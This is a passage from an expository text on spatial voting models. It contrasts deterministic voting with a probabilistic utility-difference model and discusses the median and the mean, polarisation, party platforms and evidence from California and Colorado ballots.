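Premise 3 is easy to overlook because the Median Voter Theorem does not depend on it. Suppose the citizens at 0.8 and 1.0 have a = 1 while the other three have a = 0.5. A candidate who moves right from 0.3 gains 2 per unit from the two citizens on the right and loses only 1.5 per unit from the other three. The best position is now 0.8. A citizen who reacts twice as strongly counts as two citizens, so candidates move to a weighted median, where the rates on the two sides balance.

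Hanley and colleagues also count a point more than once. They consider someone who must carry heavy objects from the entrance to a waiting place, and then to whichever of n lifts arrives. Each of the n possible trips starts at the entrance, so the entrance counts n times, as much as all the lifts together. If the entrance lies between the outermost lifts, it is the best place to wait.

If positions vary in two or more respects, contrary to premise 1, some position still has the smallest total distance to all opinions, but we can no longer find it by counting citizens to the left and right.

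The median result does not always require premise 6's restriction to two candidates. In *Equilibrium in Multicandidate Probabilistic Spatial Voting*, Lin, Enelow and Dorussen (1999) study candidates who maximise their expected vote when nobody abstains and each voter's utility includes a random element for each candidate. If a candidate's expected vote is a concave function, there is an equilibrium in which all the candidates stand at the "minimum-sum point", the position with the smallest total distance to all voters' opinions, which on a line is the median. Whether the concavity condition holds depends on how uncertain voters' choices are.

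## How the result differs from deterministic voting

In the linear utility-difference model with absolute-value utility, the median is a dominant position, so it maximises a candidate's vote share wherever the opponent stands. Under deterministic voting, the median is still the only equilibrium for two candidates who maximise vote share, but it can be a poor reply to an opponent who stands elsewhere.

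Suppose the opponent stands at 1.0, the far right of the five-voter electorate. The table compares two replies, 0.3 (the median) and 0.7. The last two columns use the linear model with a = 1 and full turnout.

| Opinion | Certain vote for 0.3? | Certain vote for 0.7? | Chance of voting for 0.3 | Chance of voting for 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | yes | yes | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| 0.1 | yes | yes | 0.85 | 0.65 |
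| 0.3 | yes | yes | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| 0.8 | no | yes | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| 1.0 | no | no | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Total | 3 | 4 | 3.05 | 2.85 |

Under deterministic voting, a candidate who moves from 0.3 to 0.7 wins over the citizen at 0.8 and loses nobody. The three citizens on the left are now much farther from the candidate, but they are farther still from the opponent, so they vote as before. In the linear model, the same move gains 0.2 of a vote from each of the two citizens on the right and loses 0.2 from each of the three on the left.

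Under deterministic voting, a candidate at 0.3 still wins by three votes to two, and the median remains dominant for a candidate who cares only about winning. Osborne stresses in his textbook that such a candidate can choose the median whatever they expect the opponent to do. For candidates who want as many votes as possible, the same is true in the linear model but not under deterministic voting.

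### Which citizens respond to a small move

Under deterministic voting, a small move changes only the votes of citizens near the midpoint between the candidates. If a candidate moves a distance s towards the opponent, the midpoint moves by s/2, and the candidate gains the votes of the citizens the midpoint passes. In a continuous electorate with density g, the gain in vote share is about g(midpoint) × s/2. The gain is never negative, so a candidate who wants more votes keeps moving towards the opponent, even after passing the median.

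In the linear model everyone responds, so a candidate who has passed the median loses vote share by going further, wherever the opponent is.

The next table shows both effects for opinions spread evenly from 0 to 1, with the opponent at 0.8 and a = 1.

| Candidate's position | Vote share, deterministic | Vote share, linear model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 55% | 52.5% |
| 0.5 | 65% | 54.5% |
| 0.7 | 75% | 52.5% |
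| 0.79 | 79.5% | 50.3% |
| 0.8 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.81 | 19.5% | 49.7% |

Under deterministic voting, a candidate's vote share rises as the candidate approaches the opponent, then drops sharply as the candidate crosses to the other side. The candidate therefore has no best reply to an opponent at 0.8. A position of 0.799 wins more votes than 0.79, and 0.7999 wins more still, but 0.8 only ties. The sharp drop disappears only when the opponent is at the median, because half the electorate is then on each side of the opponent.

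The jump is hard to take literally because, as Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam point out, deterministic voting assumes that voters can distinguish very small differences in policy with complete certainty. In the linear model, a candidate who moves from 0.79 to 0.81 loses about 0.6 of a percentage point.

### The size of the lead

When one candidate is at the median, 0.3, and the other is at the mean, 0.44, the candidate at the median wins three votes to two under deterministic voting. In the linear model, that candidate leads by 2.57 votes to 2.43 on average and, if the five voters vote independently, wins about 53 per cent of the time. With a million citizens at each of the five opinions, the candidate at the median still has an expected vote share of only 51.4 per cent, but is practically certain to win.

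The size of the median's lead also varies with the opponent's position in the linear model. Under deterministic voting, the median beats 0.31, 0.44 and 1.0 by one vote each, because the same three citizens are on its side of the midpoint every time. In the linear model, its expected margin is 0.01 votes against 0.31, 0.14 against 0.44 and 1.1 against 1.0. The last is larger than the deterministic margin because the citizens at 0.8 and 1.0 sometimes vote for the median too.

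If neither candidate is at the median, the two models can predict different leaders. With one candidate at 0 and the other at 0.7, the candidate at 0 is nearer to the median voter and wins three to two under deterministic voting. But the total distance to the five opinions is 2.2 from 0 and 2.1 from 0.7, so in the linear model the candidate at 0.7 leads by 2.55 expected votes to 2.45. With a million citizens at each opinion, the leader in each model would be nearly certain to win.

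### Two dimensions

The models differ more when positions vary in two respects, such as taxes and immigration. Suppose three citizens, A, B and C, have opinions at the corners of an equilateral triangle with sides of length 1, and each judges a position by its straight-line distance from their own opinion. One candidate stands at the centre of the triangle and the other halfway between A and B.

The centre is 0.58 from every corner. The point halfway between A and B is 0.5 from each of them but 0.87 from C. Under deterministic voting, A and B therefore vote for the halfway point, which beats the centre two to one. Any position between the two points would also beat the centre.

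In the linear model with a = 1, A and B each prefer the halfway point by only 0.08, while C prefers the centre by 0.29, so the centre leads by 0.13 votes. The centre is still dominant because it has the smallest total distance of any position, 1.73 compared with 1.87 for the halfway point. Lin and colleagues call this position the "minimum-sum point".

No position has a smaller total distance to the citizens than the centre. If an arrow of length 1 points from the candidate towards each citizen, a small step reduces the distance to a citizen by the step's length times the cosine of the angle between the step and that citizen's arrow. At the centre the three arrows are 120 degrees apart and add up to zero, so a very small step in any direction gains as much as it loses. This balancing point is the minimum because the total distance is shaped like a bowl. On a line the arrows can point only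 left or right, so adding them up amounts to counting the citizens on each side.

As on a line, it doesn't matter how far away a citizen is. If C moved farther out along the line from the centre through C's corner, C's arrow would stay the same and so would the best position, though the value of a might have to be smaller to keep the voting probabilities between 0 and 1.

### Plott's symmetry condition

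Majority rule requires a stricter kind of balance. In 1967 the political economist Charles Plott worked out when a position in two or more dimensions cannot be beaten by majority vote. Miller gives a geometric version for an odd number of citizens who judge positions by their straight-line distance from their own opinions. A position is unbeaten if it matches one citizen's opinion and the other citizens can be paired so that the two opinions in each pair lie on opposite sides of the position, on a straight line through it. If no two citizens share an opinion, a position is unbeaten only under this arrangement.

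Plott's condition requires the arrows to cancel in opposite pairs, whereas the linear model only requires them to balance overall. The three arrows at the centre of the triangle balance, but no two are opposite.

When Plott's condition holds, both models give the same position. The pairing argument that Schwertman and colleagues use for the median on a line also applies here, because the unbeaten position lies directly between the members of every pair and at zero distance from the remaining citizen.

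The condition rarely holds. Osborne shows that with three citizens it requires all three opinions to be on a line. Four citizens are an exception, because in two dimensions they always have an unbeaten position. If their opinions form a four-sided figure with no corner pointing inwards, that position is where the diagonals cross. With five or more citizens there is usually no unbeaten position. The condition is not much easier to meet in a large electorate. *Conditions for Voting Equilibria in Continuous Voter Distributions* (McKelvey, Ordeshook and Ungar, 1980) extends it to a continuum of voters. With straight-line distances, every wedge of opinions that starts at the unbeaten position must contain as many citizens as the wedge directly opposite.

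A small change in one citizen's position can also break the condition without overturning the linear result. Suppose one citizen is at the origin and four others are one unit to the north, south, east and west. No position beats the origin. If the eastern citizen moves north by 0.1, a candidate who takes a very small step almost due north, leaning slightly west, gets nearer to the northern, eastern and western citizens and so beats the origin three to two. In the linear model the origin remains the best position, because a small step north reduces the candidate's total distance to the four outer citizens by only about a tenth of the step's length, but increases the distance to the citizen at the origin by the full length.

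When every position can be beaten by another, majority preferences can form a cycle. In the triangle, this happens with three positions, the first on side AB, 0.4 from A and 0.6 from B; the second on BC, 0.4 from B and 0.6 from C; and the third on CA, 0.4 from C and 0.6 from A. B and C prefer the second to the first, C and A prefer the third to the second, and A and B prefer the first to the third. In the linear model the three positions tie, because the distances from each to the three voters add up to 1.87.

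Richard McKelvey proved in the 1970s that when no position is unbeaten, such cycles extend over the whole space, so some series of majority votes can lead from any position to any other. Miller thinks people have exaggerated the chaos this implies. Most positions far from the middle still lose to most positions near it. In the triangle, for example, the centre beats every position farther from it than the corners are. Deterministic voting therefore still favours central positions in two dimensions, even though it doesn't give candidates a single place to settle.

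Duggan attributes the missing equilibrium under deterministic voting to jumps in candidates' payoffs and to the fact that a compromise between two good positions can be worse than both. Against an opponent at the centre of the triangle, the midpoint of AB and the midpoint of BC both win two to one, but the position halfway between those midpoints loses two to one because it is nearer to B and farther from A and C than the centre is. Neither problem arises in the linear model when utility falls in proportion to distance. Vote shares then change without jumps, and a compromise between two positions never has a larger total distance from the voters than the worse of the two.

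The comparison depends on how citizens measure distance. Suppose each citizen adds the distance on taxes to the distance on immigration. Osborne proves that when the number of such citizens is odd, the position combining the median opinion on taxes with the median opinion on immigration beats every other under majority rule. Candidates choose the same position in the linear model, because the total distance splits into one sum for each issue and the median minimises each sum. With three or more issues, majority rule can again fail to produce a winner, but the argument for the linear model still holds because it applies to each issue separately.

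### What evidence could tell the models apart

Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam write that their model "cannot describe" deterministic voting but can "exactly capture" its collective result, the election of the median opinion. It cannot describe deterministic voting because p in the linear model is a difference between two utilities. If a citizen prefers y₁ to y₂ and y₂ to y₃, the value of p for y₁ against y₃ must therefore equal the sum of its values for y₁ against y₂ and for y₂ against y₃. Under deterministic voting all three values are 1, but the sum would require the first to be 2.

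Their claim about the collective result depends on defining an election as a rule that takes the distribution of opinions in the electorate and returns the winner's opinion. The rule includes the candidates' choice of positions. On a line with a single median, deterministic and probabilistic voting both return the median, so anything that depends only on the rule, such as how much an opinion is represented, is the same in both. This equivalence is enough for their purposes, but it doesn't extend to contests between candidates away from the median, or in general to two dimensions.

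A researcher therefore cannot tell from the winner's position which model is right. Finding every winner at the local median would support both models. If both candidates stand there, the vote shares do not distinguish the models either, because both predict an even split.

Vote shares can help distinguish the two kinds of voting when the candidates take different positions. Under deterministic voting, everyone to the left of both candidates votes for the left-hand one. In the linear model with full turnout, each of these citizens does so with probability (1 + a × gap)/2, where the gap is the distance between the candidates. The left-hand candidate's share of this group should therefore grow as the candidates move apart, and should be the same among moderate and extreme members of the group. These citizens provide a better test than those near the midpoint between the candidates, because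 small errors in measuring opinions there could make deterministic voters look unpredictable.

Researchers can also look at how candidates respond to different opponents. A candidate who maximises vote share should move towards an off-median opponent under deterministic voting, but should ignore the opponent's position in the linear model. *Keep your Enemies Closer* (Di Tella, Kotti and colleagues, 2023) compares candidates' texts before the first and second rounds of French and American elections, scoring each text from left to right by its words. For France, it uses first rounds in which the second and third candidates finished almost level, so it was nearly random which of them faced the leader in the runoff. Leaders moved 0.46 of a standard deviation towards the opponent who qualified, relative to the one who narrowly missed out.

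This counts against the linear model's prediction that the opponent's position makes no difference, but it is not decisive, because the model assumes a fixed electorate. If supporters of the eliminated candidate stay home, a runoff against a right-wing opponent has fewer left-wing voters, and the best position moves to the right even in the linear model. Candidates might also borrow an opponent's vocabulary to answer the opponent's arguments.

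Di Tella and colleagues found no significant ideological shift of this kind in elections to the US House of Representatives, but their design could hardly have detected one. A Republican is usually to the right of both the winner and the runner-up of the Democratic primary, so a move to the left brings the Republican closer to both by the same amount. They also found that candidates adjusted more when the opponent was closer to the centre. This pattern is easier to explain if candidates mainly want to win, since under deterministic voting a candidate at the median already beats an extreme opponent and does not need extra votes.

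## How the shape of voters' utility moves the best position

In the linear utility-difference model, the shape of voters' utility determines which voters have strong preferences. Changing the shape can therefore move the best position, even if every voter still prefers nearer positions.

### Quadratic utility and the mean

Quadratic utility falls with the square of distance: u = −a²(y − x)². Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam write the constant as a² so that the limit on the range of opinion is 1/a, as for absolute-value utility. With a = 1, the five voters at 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.8 and 1.0 have a range exactly equal to this limit.

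Write x̄ for the mean opinion, and split each citizen's distance into two parts, y − x = (y − x̄) + (x̄ − x). Squaring this and adding over all n citizens gives

Σ(y − x)² = n(y − x̄)² + Σ(x − x̄)².

The cross term, 2(y − x̄)Σ(x̄ − x), is zero because deviations from the mean sum to zero. The last sum does not depend on the candidate's position, so the total is smallest when y = x̄. A candidate at the mean leads a candidate at y by a²n(y − x̄)².

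In the five-voter electorate, the mean is 0.44 and the median is 0.3, so a candidate at the mean leads a candidate at the median by 5 × 0.14² = 0.098 votes, or 2.549 expected votes to 2.451 with full turnout. Under absolute-value utility, the candidate at the median led by 0.14 votes. The table gives each citizen's utility from 0.44 minus their utility from 0.3, with a = 1.

| Opinion | Absolute-value utility | Quadratic utility |
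|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.14 | −0.1036 |
| 0.1 | −0.14 | −0.0756 |
| 0.3 | −0.14 | −0.0196 |
| 0.8 | 0.14 | 0.1204 |
| 1.0 | 0.14 | 0.1764 |
| Total | −0.14 | 0.0980 |

The citizen at 0.3 has exactly the same position as one candidate but hardly cares who wins, because squared distance is tiny close to one's own opinion. The citizen at 1.0 cares most. Under quadratic utility, a citizen's preference for y₁ over y₂ is a²(y₂ − y₁)(y₁ + y₂ − 2x), which keeps growing in magnitude as x moves outwards. Under absolute-value utility, it stops growing once x is outside both candidates' positions.

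Voters' distances from the mean add up to 0.92 on both the left (0.44 + 0.34 + 0.14) and the right (0.36 + 0.56). The median instead has equal numbers of voters on each side.

The two positions, the mean and the median, are at most one standard deviation apart. The gap between them is at most the average distance from the median. Because the median minimises average distance, this is at most the average distance from the mean, which is at most the standard deviation. The five opinions have a standard deviation of 0.39 and a gap of 0.14. If opinions are symmetric around a centre, the gap is zero and candidates go to the same position under either utility.

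### Hinich's case against the median

The political scientist Melvin Hinich used the quadratic case to attack the Median Voter Theorem in *Equilibrium in spatial voting* (1977), whose subtitle calls the median result "an artifact". As McKelvey and Patty (1999) summarise the argument in *A Theory of Voting in Large Elections*, Hinich constructed examples on a line in which votes are probabilistic and the candidates are in equilibrium away from the median. With quadratic utility, the equilibrium is at the mean. If the median equilibrium disappears as soon as votes become uncertain, the theorem seems to depend on the unrealistic assumption that every vote is certain.

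The examples show that two candidates, a single line and single-peaked preferences do not guarantee that the median is the best position once voting is probabilistic. Uncertainty alone does not move the candidates, because with absolute-value utility the votes are just as uncertain and the median is still the best position. Uncertainty lets the strength of preferences affect the result, and quadratic utility gives the strongest preferences to the voters farthest from the candidates. Both are needed to bring the candidates to the mean.

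The mean depends on quadratic utility as much as the median depends on absolute-value utility, so neither is more of an artifact than the other. If utility falls with the fourth power of distance, the best position for the five voters is about 0.48. Higher powers bring it closer to 0.5, halfway between the two most extreme citizens.

Duggan also objects to the idea that the slightest uncertainty moves candidates to the mean, because with very little uncertainty there may be no pure-strategy equilibrium.

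### Between the median and the mean

Absolute-value utility has a sharp corner at the citizen's own opinion, which is hard to believe in literally. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam give a form that rounds it off:

u = −√(a²(y − x)² + b²).

Far from the citizen's opinion, this curve is almost a straight line with slope a, and close to it the curve is round, like quadratic utility. The constant b sets the width of the rounded part. The best position is close to the median when b is very small and close to the mean when b is very large.

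A candidate who moves slightly towards a citizen now gains in proportion to

a²|y − x| / √(a²(y − x)² + b²),

which is the citizen's pull on the candidate. The pull is zero at the citizen's own opinion and rises towards a with distance. At the best position, the pulls from the left and from the right are equal. With a = 1 and b = 0.3, this happens at about 0.378. The three citizens to the left of that point pull with strengths 0.78, 0.68 and 0.25, and the two on the right pull with strengths 0.81 and 0.90.

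| b (with a = 1) | Best position |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 |
| 0.1 | 0.311 |
| 0.3 | 0.378 |
| 1 | 0.431 |
| Very large | 0.440 |

With b = 0.1 the candidate is within about 0.01 of the median, so a little rounding barely changes the median result. The result fails badly only when the rounded part is wide compared with the distances between citizens and candidates, because most citizens are then on that part, where greater distance means a stronger pull.

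### Citizens who react more strongly than others

Even with absolute-value utility, candidates converge to a weighted median if the steepness, a, differs between citizens. Citizens at or to the left of this position account for at least half the total steepness, as do citizens at or to its right. The position minimises Σaᵢ|y − xᵢ|, where aᵢ is the steepness of citizen i.

If the citizens at 0, 0.1 and 0.3 have a weight of 1 each, and those at 0.8 and 1.0 have a weight of 3 each, the total weight is 9. The weighted median is where the running total from the left passes half of that, 4.5. The running total reaches 3 at 0.3 and 6 at 0.8, so the best position moves from 0.3 to 0.8. The weighted total distance is 4.1 from 0.3 and 2.6 from 0.8. If the weights stand for steepnesses of 1/3 and 1, which keep all the probabilities between 0 and 1, the candidate at 0.8 leads the one at 0.3 by (4.1 −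 2.6)/3 = 0.5 votes.

With so few voters, the change is abrupt. The best position stays at 0.3 as long as the two right-hand citizens have weights below 1.5 each. At 1.5, every position from 0.3 to 0.8 is equally good, and above 1.5, 0.8 is best. With quadratic utility, the best position is the weighted mean, which moves smoothly as the weights change. For weights of 1, 1, 1, 3 and 3, it is about 0.64.

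In a continuous electorate, the median stays the best position if average steepness is the same on both sides of it, however much individuals vary. The best position moves away from the median when the more responsive citizens are mostly on one side.

One reason for unequal steepness is unequal party loyalty, since the people who are easiest to sway get the most weight. Lindbeck and Weibull apply this to redistribution. They assume that party biases have the same single-peaked, symmetric distribution in every group, differing only in its average, and that everyone has the same taste for consumption. Both parties then promise most to the groups with the weakest average loyalty. If the poor lean towards one party and the rich towards the other, both parties favour middle-income earners so heavily that this group ends up with the highest net income.

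On a left–right line, weakly attached voters attract candidates in the same way. The median remains the best position if these voters are spread evenly around it, but both candidates move right if most of them are, say, suburban conservatives.

Such weights can also be implicit in a model's choice of units. McKelvey and Patty assume that the random part of utility has the same distribution for every voter, which, they note, implicitly fixes the scale of each voter's utility and therefore how much each voter counts. Treating a = 1 as the obvious value for all five citizens makes the same assumption.

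### How much each opinion counts

The representation of an opinion is r = δy/c, where δy is the shift in the outcome when one citizen's opinion shifts by c. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam stress that a citizen who agrees with the winner has no representation if the winner would have taken the same position anyway.

For smooth utility that depends only on y − x, the measure follows from the condition for the best position y*, which is that the slopes of all citizens' utilities add up to zero: Σu′(y* − xᵢ) = 0. Shift citizen j's opinion by a small amount c and let the best position shift by δy to restore the balance. To first order, δy × Σu″(y* − xᵢ) = c × u″(y* − xⱼ), and so

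rⱼ = u″(y* − xⱼ) / Σu″(y* − xᵢ).

A voter's representation is therefore their share of the total curvature. The more sharply a voter's utility curves at the outcome, the more their pull changes when their opinion shifts. The shares must add up to 1, because if everyone's opinion moved right by c, the best position would also move right by c.

The formula covers quadratic utility and the in-between form. The entries for absolute-value utility, which bends only at its corner, come from moving the opinions directly.

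| Opinion | Absolute-value (outcome 0.3) | In-between, b = 0.3 (outcome 0.378) | Quadratic (outcome 0.44) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.132 | 0.2 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.217 | 0.2 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.499 | 0.2 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.107 | 0.2 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.045 | 0.2 |

Quadratic utility has the same curvature everywhere, so each of n citizens has representation 1/n. In the intermediate case, representation is proportional to (1 + a²(x − y*)²/b²)^(−3/2), which is highest at the outcome and falls with distance but never reaches zero.

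The table gives reasons other than realism to choose between the median and the mean. The mean gives everyone equal influence over small changes, but one person can also shift the outcome a long way by adopting a very extreme opinion, whereas the median does not depend on how extreme anyone's opinion is.

### Alienation and bell-shaped utility

In all these cases, a citizen far from both candidates cares at least as much about the choice between them as a citizen slightly closer in. Real voters may lose interest instead. Someone on the far left may see so little to like in either a centrist or a conservative that they stay at home. Political scientists call this alienation. Since a citizen who abstains has p = 0, alienation requires utility to level off at a distance. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam use a bell-shaped curve:

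u = exp(−(y − x)²/(2a²)).

Here a is a width, so a larger a means citizens tolerate more distance. Utility is 1 at the citizen's own opinion, 0.61 at distance a, 0.14 at 2a and 0.01 at 3a. Utility lies between 0 and 1, so utility differences cannot exceed 1, and the model no longer restricts the range of opinion.

The best position depends heavily on the width a. If a is very large, all the voters are near the top of the bell, where the curve is almost quadratic, so the best position is close to the mean. For the five voters, the best position is 0.37 when a = 0.5. It drops to 0.06 when a = 0.1, because a candidate there appeals strongly to the voters at 0 and 0.1, and no other two voters are so close together.

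The curvature of the bell changes sign at distance a. Citizens within that distance of the outcome have positive representation, while those beyond it have negative representation, meaning that when they move, the outcome moves in the opposite direction. With a = 0.5, the representations of the five opinions, from left to right, are 0.188, 0.334, 0.527, 0.096 and −0.145. If the citizen at 1.0 moves to 1.1, the best position falls from 0.369 to 0.350. The move reduces the already small gain that a candidate near 0.37 gets from that citizen by shifting right, so the gain from shifting towards the citizens on the left now outweighs it.

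Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam describe the same effect with a centre-left candidate and a right-wing one. As left-wing citizens move farther left, they become less willing to vote for the centre-left candidate, which helps the right-wing candidate. In later elections, candidates have less reason to compete for these citizens, and the outcome drifts rightwards.

Negative representation is strongest at about 1.7 times the width, where representation is −0.45 times its value at the outcome. It fades farther out because voters there already have so little support for either candidate that it can't fall much more. In this model, negative representation requires utility that is not concave, so neither absolute-value nor quadratic utility can produce it.

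### A polarised electorate with two best positions

Bell-shaped utility can also give the sum of utilities two peaks. Suppose the electorate consists of two camps, with opinions normally distributed around −Δ and Δ. Both distributions have standard deviation σ, and the camps have sizes w₁ and w₂. Averaging a bell of width a over a normal distribution produces a wider bell, whose squared width is s² = a² + σ². A candidate therefore maximises

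w₁exp(−(y + Δ)²/(2s²)) + w₂exp(−(y − Δ)²/(2s²)).

Setting the derivative to zero and rearranging gives

(Δ + y)/(Δ − y) = (w₂/w₁) × exp(2yΔ/s²).

Half the logarithm of the left-hand side is the inverse hyperbolic tangent of y/Δ, so the condition becomes

y/Δ = tanh(Jy/Δ + h), where J = Δ²/(a² + σ²) and h = ½ ln(w₂/w₁).

J measures polarisation. It rises as the camps move apart and falls as opinions within each camp become more varied or citizens become more tolerant of distance. The number h is positive if the right-hand camp is larger, negative if the left-hand camp is larger and zero if the camps are the same size.

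The function tanh rises from −1 to 1 in an S-shape, with slope 1 at the origin. With equal camps and J no greater than 1, the curve tanh(Jy/Δ) meets the line y/Δ only at y = 0, so the centre is the single best position. When J is above 1, the curve is steeper than the line at y = 0 and crosses it again on each side. These two outer solutions are the best positions, and the centre is the worst position between them.

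Take a = σ = 1 and Δ = 2, so that J = 4/2 = 2. The outer solutions of y/Δ = tanh(2y/Δ) are y/Δ = ±0.9575, so the best positions are about −1.9 and 1.9, almost in the middle of each camp. The average citizen gets a utility of 0.36 from a candidate at either position, but 0.26 from one at the centre. A candidate at the centre, which is both the median and the mean, therefore trails a candidate at 1.9 by 10 per cent of the electorate.

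The candidate at 1.9 has enthusiastic supporters on one side, while citizens on the other side are mostly indifferent between the two candidates. A typical citizen at 2 gets utility of nearly 1 from the candidate at 1.9 and 0.14 from the one at the centre, a difference of 0.86. A typical citizen at −2 also gets 0.14 from the central candidate but almost nothing from the one at 1.9, so they prefer the central candidate by only 0.14.

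Two candidates can now be in equilibrium at opposite ends, each with an even chance of winning. The best position is also sensitive to small changes in the electorate. If the right-hand camp grows from 49 to 51 per cent of voters, the best position jumps from about −1.9 to 1.9, while the median moves only from about −0.18 to 0.18. With J = 0.5, the same change would move the best position by less than a tenth of Δ.

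Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam call an election unstable if an arbitrarily small change in opinion can produce such a jump, and they prove that every unstable election contains negatively represented opinions. The proof assumes only that shifting everyone's opinion by the same amount shifts the outcome by that amount, so it does not depend on bell-shaped utility. If one citizen moves right by a tiny amount ε and the outcome jumps left, that citizen is negatively represented. Suppose instead that the outcome jumps right by C, which is much larger than ε. If that citizen stays still and everyone else moves left by ε, the opinions are the same as after the citizen's move, but all shifted left by ε. The outcome therefore still jumps right, by C − ε. Everyone who moved went left and the outcome went right, so some of their opinions must be negatively represented.

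In the example with J = 2, if the left camp is slightly larger and the winner stands at −1.9, negative representation affects everyone more than one unit from that position. These voters include almost all of the right camp and about a third of the left camp.

### Party platforms from 1944 to 2012

The equation for y/Δ also describes magnetization in the mean-field Ising model, a standard model of a material that becomes magnetic below a critical temperature. For J slightly above 1, expanding tanh gives y/Δ ≈ ±√(3(J − 1)), so the best positions separate quickly at first as J rises past 1, and then more slowly.

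Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam looked for this square-root pattern in the platforms that the Democratic and Republican parties publish every four years. They used word counts by Soren Jordan, Clayton Webb and B. Dan Wood, who had combined machine learning with human judgement to decide which common words were polarising. For each party, Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam calculated the share of polarising words and subtracted the party's lowest value. Both lows were in 1948, at 2.6 per cent for the Democrats and 6.9 per cent for the Republicans.

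They then fitted a curve that stays at zero until some year and rises with the square root of the time since that year. In the best fit, the rise starts in mid-1970 and reaches about 5 percentage points by 2012. The curve accounts for 86 per cent of the variation in the Democratic figures and 89 per cent in the Republican ones.

The fit is good, but it is weak evidence for the mechanism. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam accept that real elections are unlikely to follow the model exactly and that nothing guarantees a simple relation between polarisation and time. They expect the square-root relation only near the transition, yet they fit it to four decades. They do not compare it with an alternative, such as a straight line starting in 1970. The data cover only 18 platforms for each party and measure the parties' vocabulary, which may not track the positions of the candidates who won.

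A rival explanation in the same paper is that the parties changed how they choose presidential nominees in the early 1970s. If each party picks the nominee its own members like best, the nominees will stand near the centres of the two camps whatever the shape of voters' utility in the general election. The change could have separated the platforms even if voters had absolute-value utility.

### Evidence from ballots

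In a 1995 survey of spatial models, Osborne disliked the implication of concave utility that "extremists are highly sensitive to differences between moderate candidates", but knew of no convincing evidence either way. Conevska and Mutlu (2025) quote this remark in *When do voters stop caring?* and report that there is still little evidence on the shape of voters' utility. Their test uses millions of anonymous ballots from the 2020 general election in California and Colorado.

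The test measures how a citizen's preference between the two candidates changes as both get farther away, while the difference between their distances from the citizen stays the same.

| Utility as a function of distance | Preference between the candidates as both get farther away |
|---|---|
| Linear (absolute-value) | Stays the same |
| Concave (such as quadratic) | Gets stronger |
| Convex (falls steeply at first, then levels off) | Gets weaker |
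| Reverse S-shaped (such as the bell) | Gets stronger, then weaker |

California and Colorado had both asked voters to decide many policy questions on the same ballot. Conevska and Mutlu used the questions on which the parties took opposing sides, ten in California and nine in Colorado, and grouped voters by how often they sided with the Republicans. They had complete answers from 6.05 million voters in California and 2.6 million in Colorado. They judged a group's indifference by how many of its members left a race blank and by how evenly the group split between the candidates. Everyone in the data had cast a ballot, so the effort of getting to the polls can't explain the blanks.

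The simplest comparison comes from California, where the top two candidates in a primary go on to the general election even if they belong to the same party. In 2020 this produced 21 races for Congress and the state legislature between two Democrats. The more conservative a group of voters was, the farther it was from both candidates and the more of its members left the race blank. This held even among people who had voted only for Democrats in other races, so loyalty to the Republican Party cannot fully explain it. In the two races between Republicans, liberal groups abstained most.

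In these races, absolute-value utility predicts no change in blank votes as voters get more distant, and quadratic utility predicts fewer, so the result counts against both, and more strongly against quadratic utility. The result does not distinguish convex utility from bell-shaped utility. Distant voters might also leave more blanks because they know less about the two candidates. Conevska and Mutlu reply that people who expect to care little about a choice have little reason to learn about it, so indifference could cause the ignorance.

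To distinguish between the two remaining shapes, they looked at moderate groups, whose votes split most evenly, in races between a Democrat and a Republican. They inferred how polarised each pair of candidates was, on an index from 0 to 1, from each candidate's support among the voters most aligned with that candidate's party. In races with below-average polarisation, moderates' abstention fell by about 8 percentage points in California and 3 in Colorado for each 0.1 increase in the index. In races with above-average polarisation, it rose by about 3 points in California and 2 in Colorado for the same increase. Moderates' votes also became more predictable and then less so as polarisation rose, which is the pattern of a reverse S.

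The second comparison is less secure than the first. The index does not show which candidate is more extreme. If only the Republican moves away from the centre, a moderate with absolute-value utility will also develop a stronger preference, because the difference between the voter's distances to the two candidates grows. The regressions also use hundreds of thousands of ballots or more, but polarisation varies only from race to race, so the tiny standard errors may make the estimates look more precise than they are.

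Bell-shaped utility is supposed to represent alienation, but Conevska and Mutlu take the turning point as evidence against alienation. They use the word for a stricter theory in which abstention depends only on how much a citizen likes the better candidate. Under that theory, moderates should abstain more and more as both candidates move away. With bell-shaped utility, abstention depends on how much more a citizen likes one candidate than the other, and this difference can first grow and then shrink.

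Legislators seem to behave in a similar way. In *The Structure of Utility in Spatial Models of Voting*, Carroll, Lewis and colleagues (2012) analysed legislators' recorded votes with a model that allows utility to be a mixture of quadratic and bell-shaped curves. According to Conevska and Mutlu, the reverse S-shape fitted these votes best. Legislators follow politics for a living, so their indifference to distant alternatives is less likely to come from ignorance, but they also face party discipline and may not resemble ordinary voters.

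If voters' utility does have this bell shape, how far candidates should stand from the median depends on the distribution of opinion. In an electorate with a single symmetric hump, the best position is still the median. With two distant camps, the best position can be far from the median, but only if J exceeds 1. J depends on how the width of the bell compares with the distance between the camps. We can't tell from the ballots whether J exceeds 1, because Conevska and Mutlu could rank their groups from left to right but could not measure the distances between them.

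## Whether the median survives other voting probabilities

In the linear utility-difference model, a given gain in utility raises a candidate's chance of a vote by the same amount whether the voter is undecided or leans heavily to one side. Real voters probably respond less evenly. A small concession may win over someone who is almost indifferent but leave a committed supporter of the other side unmoved.

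A response function F allows for this by turning a utility difference into a probability. If everyone votes, a citizen with opinion x votes for the first candidate with probability

F(d), where d = u(x, y₁) − u(x, y₂),

and for the second with probability 1 − F(d). A larger d never lowers F(d). In the linear model, F(d) = (1 + d)/2. If the probabilities come from private biases, uniform biases give this straight line, and biases that cluster around zero give an S-shaped curve.

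The usual S-shaped function is the logistic curve, F(d) = 1/(1 + e^(−kd)), where k sets the steepness. It has the same slope at zero as the linear function when k = 2 and comes close to deterministic voting when k = 20.

| Utility difference, d | Linear | Logistic, k = 2 | Logistic, k = 20 | Deterministic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.88 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.9997 | 1 |
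| 1 | 1 | 0.88 | Almost 1 | 1 |

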